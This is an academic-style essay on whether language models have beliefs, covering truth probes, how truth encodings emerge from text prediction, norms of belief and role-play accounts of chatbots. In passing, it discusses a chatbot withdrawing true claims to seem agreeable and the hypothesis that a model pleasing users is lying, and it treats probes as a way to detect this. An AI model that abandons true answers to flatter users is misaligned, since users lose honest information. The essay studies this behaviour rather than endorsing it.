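Shanahan (2022) gives a well-known argument for scepticism in *Talking About Large Language Models*. Suppose someone prompts a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets "Neil Armstrong". In Shanahan's view, she is really asking which words most often come next in the vast body of text that people have written. The same is true if she asks where Frodo went after the destruction of the Ring, or types "Twinkle, twinkle". To her, the answers are a fact about the world, a fact about a novel and a line from a nursery rhyme, but the model does the same thing each time.

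Shanahan concludes that a bare language model doesn't make judgements, because knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He adds that no mechanism the model uses for prediction can itself be sensitive to truth. An encyclopedia, similarly, contains much information without believing any of it. He doesn't rely on a particular theory of belief, and he allows that a larger system with a language model inside it might one day have beliefs.

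Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this argument confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system works. A model might track truth because doing so helps it predict text. In their later work on standards for belief, Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to evolution, which favoured reproduction but produced people who track the truth about some things. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, add that representing some physics would help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook.

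The reply refutes the claim that a text predictor *cannot* be sensitive to truth, but it doesn't show that any model is. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves criticized the truth probes of the time.

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate one of their doubts with a forecaster who relies entirely on her uncle's stock tips. He is always wrong, so she predicts the opposite of what he says. Her forecasts are accurate and depend only on what he tells her, but they are not his opinions, and he buys shares according to his own tips. Similarly, a probe could compute accurate probabilities from a model's hidden states without finding anything the model uses as a belief. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they therefore require a representation of truth to carry information about truth, influence what the model does, and be capable of error.

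In the journal version of *Talking about Large Language Models*, Shanahan sets a condition much closer to truth-regulation. He says a system can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can update its beliefs in response to evidence from that world. He thinks the word "belief" is a little less misleading when a chatbot can look things up and change its answer.

Shanahan and his critics are therefore closer than the talk of mere prediction suggests. Text can be evidence too, as the forecast was for the woman planning a picnic. Some current systems also get evidence that doesn't come from anyone's account of the facts. For example, a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for writing and running programs, can run a program and check whether it fails. Shanahan would still hesitate, because people learn language by living and acting together in a shared world. But this difference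 in how people acquired their sensitivity to truth doesn't show that a model has none.

### How a truth signal could come from predicting text

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain how training on text could produce a truth direction without anyone labelling statements as true or false. They suggest that true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. For example, someone who writes that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognised the first claim as false could therefore predict the second better.

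To test the idea, they trained small networks on artificial sequences of four items, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both answers in a sequence were correct. Otherwise, the researchers drew both at random from N possibilities. For a network that ignored the first answer, the probability that the second was correct would be

P(second answer correct) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

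If half the sequences are true and there are 512 possible answers, this is about 0.50. Checking the first answer helps enormously. If it is right, the probability that the second is right rises to about 0.998, and if it is wrong, the probability falls to about 0.002. When N is very large, the average improvement in prediction, measured in bits, is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This equals 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

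The networks first memorised which answer went with each subject. True and false sequences separated along a direction in their hidden states only later. In the simplest network, this separation arises because the network compares the answer it has memorised with the one in the text. If the two match, parts of the hidden state cancel out, leaving a shorter vector. The network then rescales every hidden state to the same length, which magnifies what is left, including its prediction of the next answer. It therefore predicts the next answer from memory more confidently after a true statement than after a false one.

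The evidence that falsehoods cluster in natural text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked as false about 2.1% of the events they were certain about. The chance that two events from the same article were both false was 0.0009, about twice what it would have been if they were independent. But such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a bomb didn't explode would count as mentioning a false event, so the figures may show only that denials cluster.

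The signal that Ravfogel and colleagues describe could also track the reliability of a text rather than the truth of each statement in it. Their artificial sequences can't separate the two, because a single random draw decides whether both answers are correct. In ordinary reading, though, an unreliable text can contain true statements. Someone who finds three mistakes in a guidebook should be less confident of what it says about a hotel she has never heard of, but just as sure as before that Paris is in France. A signal regulated for truth would therefore fall only for the claim about the hotel, while a signal of the text's reliability would fall for both.

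Experiments on larger models don't yet decide between these. Wrong worked examples barely changed how well one set of probes judged the next answer, which suggests that those probes weren't just tracking how reliable the text was. Many models, however, withdrew true answers after reading lists of invented statements. Ravfogel and colleagues report that false statements also bias the later predictions of models trained on ordinary text. That fits their hypothesis, but a good predictor should expect more errors in an unreliable text whether or not its own view of the facts has changed.

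Their account does give some reason to expect a model to keep the two apart. To recognise that a text is unreliable, the model has to compare its claims with a record that the text hasn't altered. If reading about a Moon hoax overwrote that record, the model could no longer use the mismatch to predict what such a writer will say next. So even predicting falsehoods well could require a fairly stable record of what is true.

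That record would still be only as good as the training text. Ravfogel and colleagues define the true answer as the one that appears most often with a subject, so they would count a popular error as true. This alone doesn't rule out belief, since the prisoner with forged newspapers also believes many falsehoods. Frequency is some indication of truth when most writers are right. But someone who follows evidence well also checks whether many reports come from a single source, and nothing in these small networks does that.

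Velleman would ask what the mechanism is for. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training resembles natural selection closely enough to give a model's internal states functions, because training keeps whatever reduces prediction errors. Truth would then be a means to reducing those errors, but it may be a means to something else in people too. In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) treats truth as a means to successful action, much as Sullivan-Bissett does.

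The comparison has a limit, because mistakes have different consequences for people and models. Someone who wrongly believes that a mushroom is edible may be poisoned even if everyone she knows agrees with her. But a model being trained to predict text is often correct when it repeats a common mistake, because the text contains the same mistake. Prediction alone therefore does little to push a model towards truth on matters where most writers are wrong. Later training can do more, but only if the people or tests that grade the model reward true answers.

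### Whether a believer must answer to a norm

The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues that, on several common views of belief, the structure of language models rules out their having beliefs. She sorts views of belief by what they say about norms. Some philosophers deny that belief has any norm. Others, whom she calls mere constitutivists, accept one, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. Normativists think the norm amounts to more than that. Her conclusion follows if either mere constitutivism or normativism is correct, and it would hold even if a probe's readings followed the evidence perfectly.

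How far her conclusion reaches depends on what it takes to be subject to a norm. Papineau distinguishes two possibilities. A norm of truth might apply to believers even if they have no idea of it. Or believers might have to be sensitive to it, meaning aware of it and at least somewhat inclined to follow it, just as a chess player can cheat a little and still be playing chess but can't ignore the rules altogether.

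If belief only requires that the norm apply, nothing in a model's structure seems to rule out belief. Shah and Velleman count toddlers and dogs as unwitting believers, and a model could be one too if truth regulated what it accepted. If belief also requires sensitivity, models face a harder test, but so do toddlers and dogs.

Models may also be somewhat sensitive to norms. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes tracking and adapting to the norms of language from owning one's commitments and being accountable for them. Leighton thinks language models are very good at tracking and adapting to norms but entirely lack the responsibility that accountability involves. A chatbot that withdraws a claim when a user points out a mistake is at least behaving as a norm of truthful speech requires. But if it also withdraws a true claim because the user appeals to their friendship, it may be following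 a norm of agreeableness instead. The experiments on pressure help to show which norm a model's behaviour fits.

Someone who rejects norms of belief can avoid this problem. Papineau describes John, who has an untreatable cancer but feels well, so he is confident he is healthy and never gets tested. His false belief spares him distress and harms nobody. Papineau says John has done nothing wrong. We can call the belief unjustified, just as we can call a chess move weak, but a player has no reason to avoid a weak move unless he has a reason to win.

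Papineau then imagines a community of "schmelievers". Like beliefs, their mental states have the function of tracking the truth, come from perception and guide action. But their society doesn't require these states to be true, and they aren't sensitive to any general norm of truth. They may have ordinary reasons to avoid particular mistakes, such as a doctor's duty to her patients, but Papineau thinks there is no further norm of belief for them to break.

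A language model that passed the bridge test might be something like a schmeliever. Hernandez Flowerman could then be right that it has no beliefs, while researchers would still have a signal that followed evidence and affected its answers. Whether they called that signal a belief would matter little to someone who wants to predict what the model will do. It would matter more to someone who wants to say that the model has made a *mistake*, and not only that it represents something false. Papineau thinks that for people, too, an "incorrect" belief is simply a false one.

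### The model, the character or the conversation

Shanahan points out that a bare language model doesn't take part in conversations. To make a simple chatbot, developers add hidden text before the user's question. In his example, this text introduces a conversation between a person and BOT, a clever and knowledgeable AI agent. The model continues the script, so the answer that Burundi is south of Rwanda is one of BOT's lines.

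Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds later proposed describing chatbots as role-playing. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, this makes it legitimate to use everyday psychological words about chatbots while avoiding the dangers of taking those words too literally. We can say Hamlet believes the ghost without saying the actor does. Likewise, we could say BOT believes Burundi is south of Rwanda and leave open whether the model believes anything.

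The role-play view fits the experiment in which a probe's reading switched with the side of a debate the model was playing. It fits less well with the results for historical characters, whose mistakes barely changed the readings after light training. This suggests the signal belonged to something other than the character.

A model's beliefs are harder to separate from those of the character it plays when that character is a helpful, well-informed assistant. A stubborn flat-earther would hold the same opinion whatever the evidence, so a state that follows the evidence is unlikely to be his. But a good assistant is supposed to give answers that follow the evidence, so its "beliefs" would usually agree with the model's, and ordinary questions couldn't show which of them a probe had found. To tell them apart, researchers would have to make the character's opinions conflict with the evidence.

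Goldstein and Levinstein first consider whether models represent the world internally. One of their main examples is a model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could identify from the model's hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers left all games that began with a particular one of them out of the training data. The model played equally well in those games, so it had evidently learned more than a list of sequences. From this and similar work, Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models count as representing the world under most of the leading theories of representation.

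They are less sure that models have beliefs, because belief also involves stable dispositions to act. For them, the most serious problem is that a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see one agent pursuing its goals. They suggest that each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another, the next day, wants to write a poem. Or the model may have a single goal in all its conversations, such as pleasing the user, in which case its changing answers show that it is lying.

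Truth probes could help choose between these answers. If the model is lying to please people, the probe's reading for a claim should stay the same while the model's answers change. If each conversation has its own agent, the reading could differ between conversations but should be fairly steady within each one. Smolin and Wilder's results give the second idea some support, since an estimate predicted a model's decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning.

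Coding agents make stable dispositions easier to find. They divide large tasks into steps, write code, test it and change their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the code, but they give three reasons for caution. The user sets the agent's goals, each session starts from a blank slate, and the philosopher Raphaël Millière has argued that current training produces only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. The point about goals seems the weakest, because a programmer who does exactly what her manager asks still has her own beliefs about why the program crashed.

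The blank slate matters more for truth-regulation, because Helton thinks a believer must be able to revise a belief in response to strong evidence. Once training is over, nothing a user says changes the numbers that store what a model has learned. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that the model can still learn within a conversation, because its hidden states change in response to the text. They suggest that, on Helton's account, a model could have beliefs that are active during a conversation even though its stored information is not belief.

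They add that people forget things too. That comparison is a little generous, because a model without any memory of earlier conversations is like a version of Sheryl who accepts that the farmers' market has moved while her friends are explaining it, then turns up on Friday again. Her friends could correct her every week with no lasting effect. Chatbots that save notes between conversations partly avoid this problem, though the change of mind then belongs to the chatbot with its notes, not to the model alone.

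According to Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, whether someone believes a proposition depends on her actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, along with changes in her thinking that we can ultimately explain in the same terms. It doesn't depend on the deep structure of her mind or brain. *Superficialism About Belief* points out that, on views that count only outward behaviour, even a creature made entirely of balsa wood would be a believer if it would always act exactly as a believer does.

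*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a related but more cautious position. People already describe chatbots as knowing and believing things, and the paper argues that this gives us some reason to accept such descriptions, though other evidence could overturn it. The argument covers only states we can understand in undemanding terms, such as belief and desire, and the paper urges greater caution about consciousness. Schwitzgebel's view is harder to apply to models because it includes conscious experience among the facts that determine belief, and nobody knows whether models have any.

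Truth-regulation still matters under superficialism, because a disposition to change one's answer after a good witness's report, but not after a coin toss, is a fact about potential behaviour. But superficialism changes what a probe can establish. For Herrmann and Levinstein, finding a belief in a model means finding an internal tag that marks claims as true or false and helps to determine the model's output. They look inside because a model's behaviour gives limited evidence and its hidden states are easy to inspect. For Schwitzgebel, a probe's reading could only be evidence of what the model would say and do.

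These approaches can lead to different conclusions about a model that reads a falsehood in its prompt and then drops it at the first challenge. If the probe had classified the falsehood as true and the model had used that classification in its answers, Herrmann and Levinstein would have some reason to say that the model briefly believed it. Schwitzgebel would look at how the model would have behaved in many other situations. If it would have dropped the claim whenever someone asked what it really thought, even if they offered no evidence, its behaviour would look more like playing along than believing.
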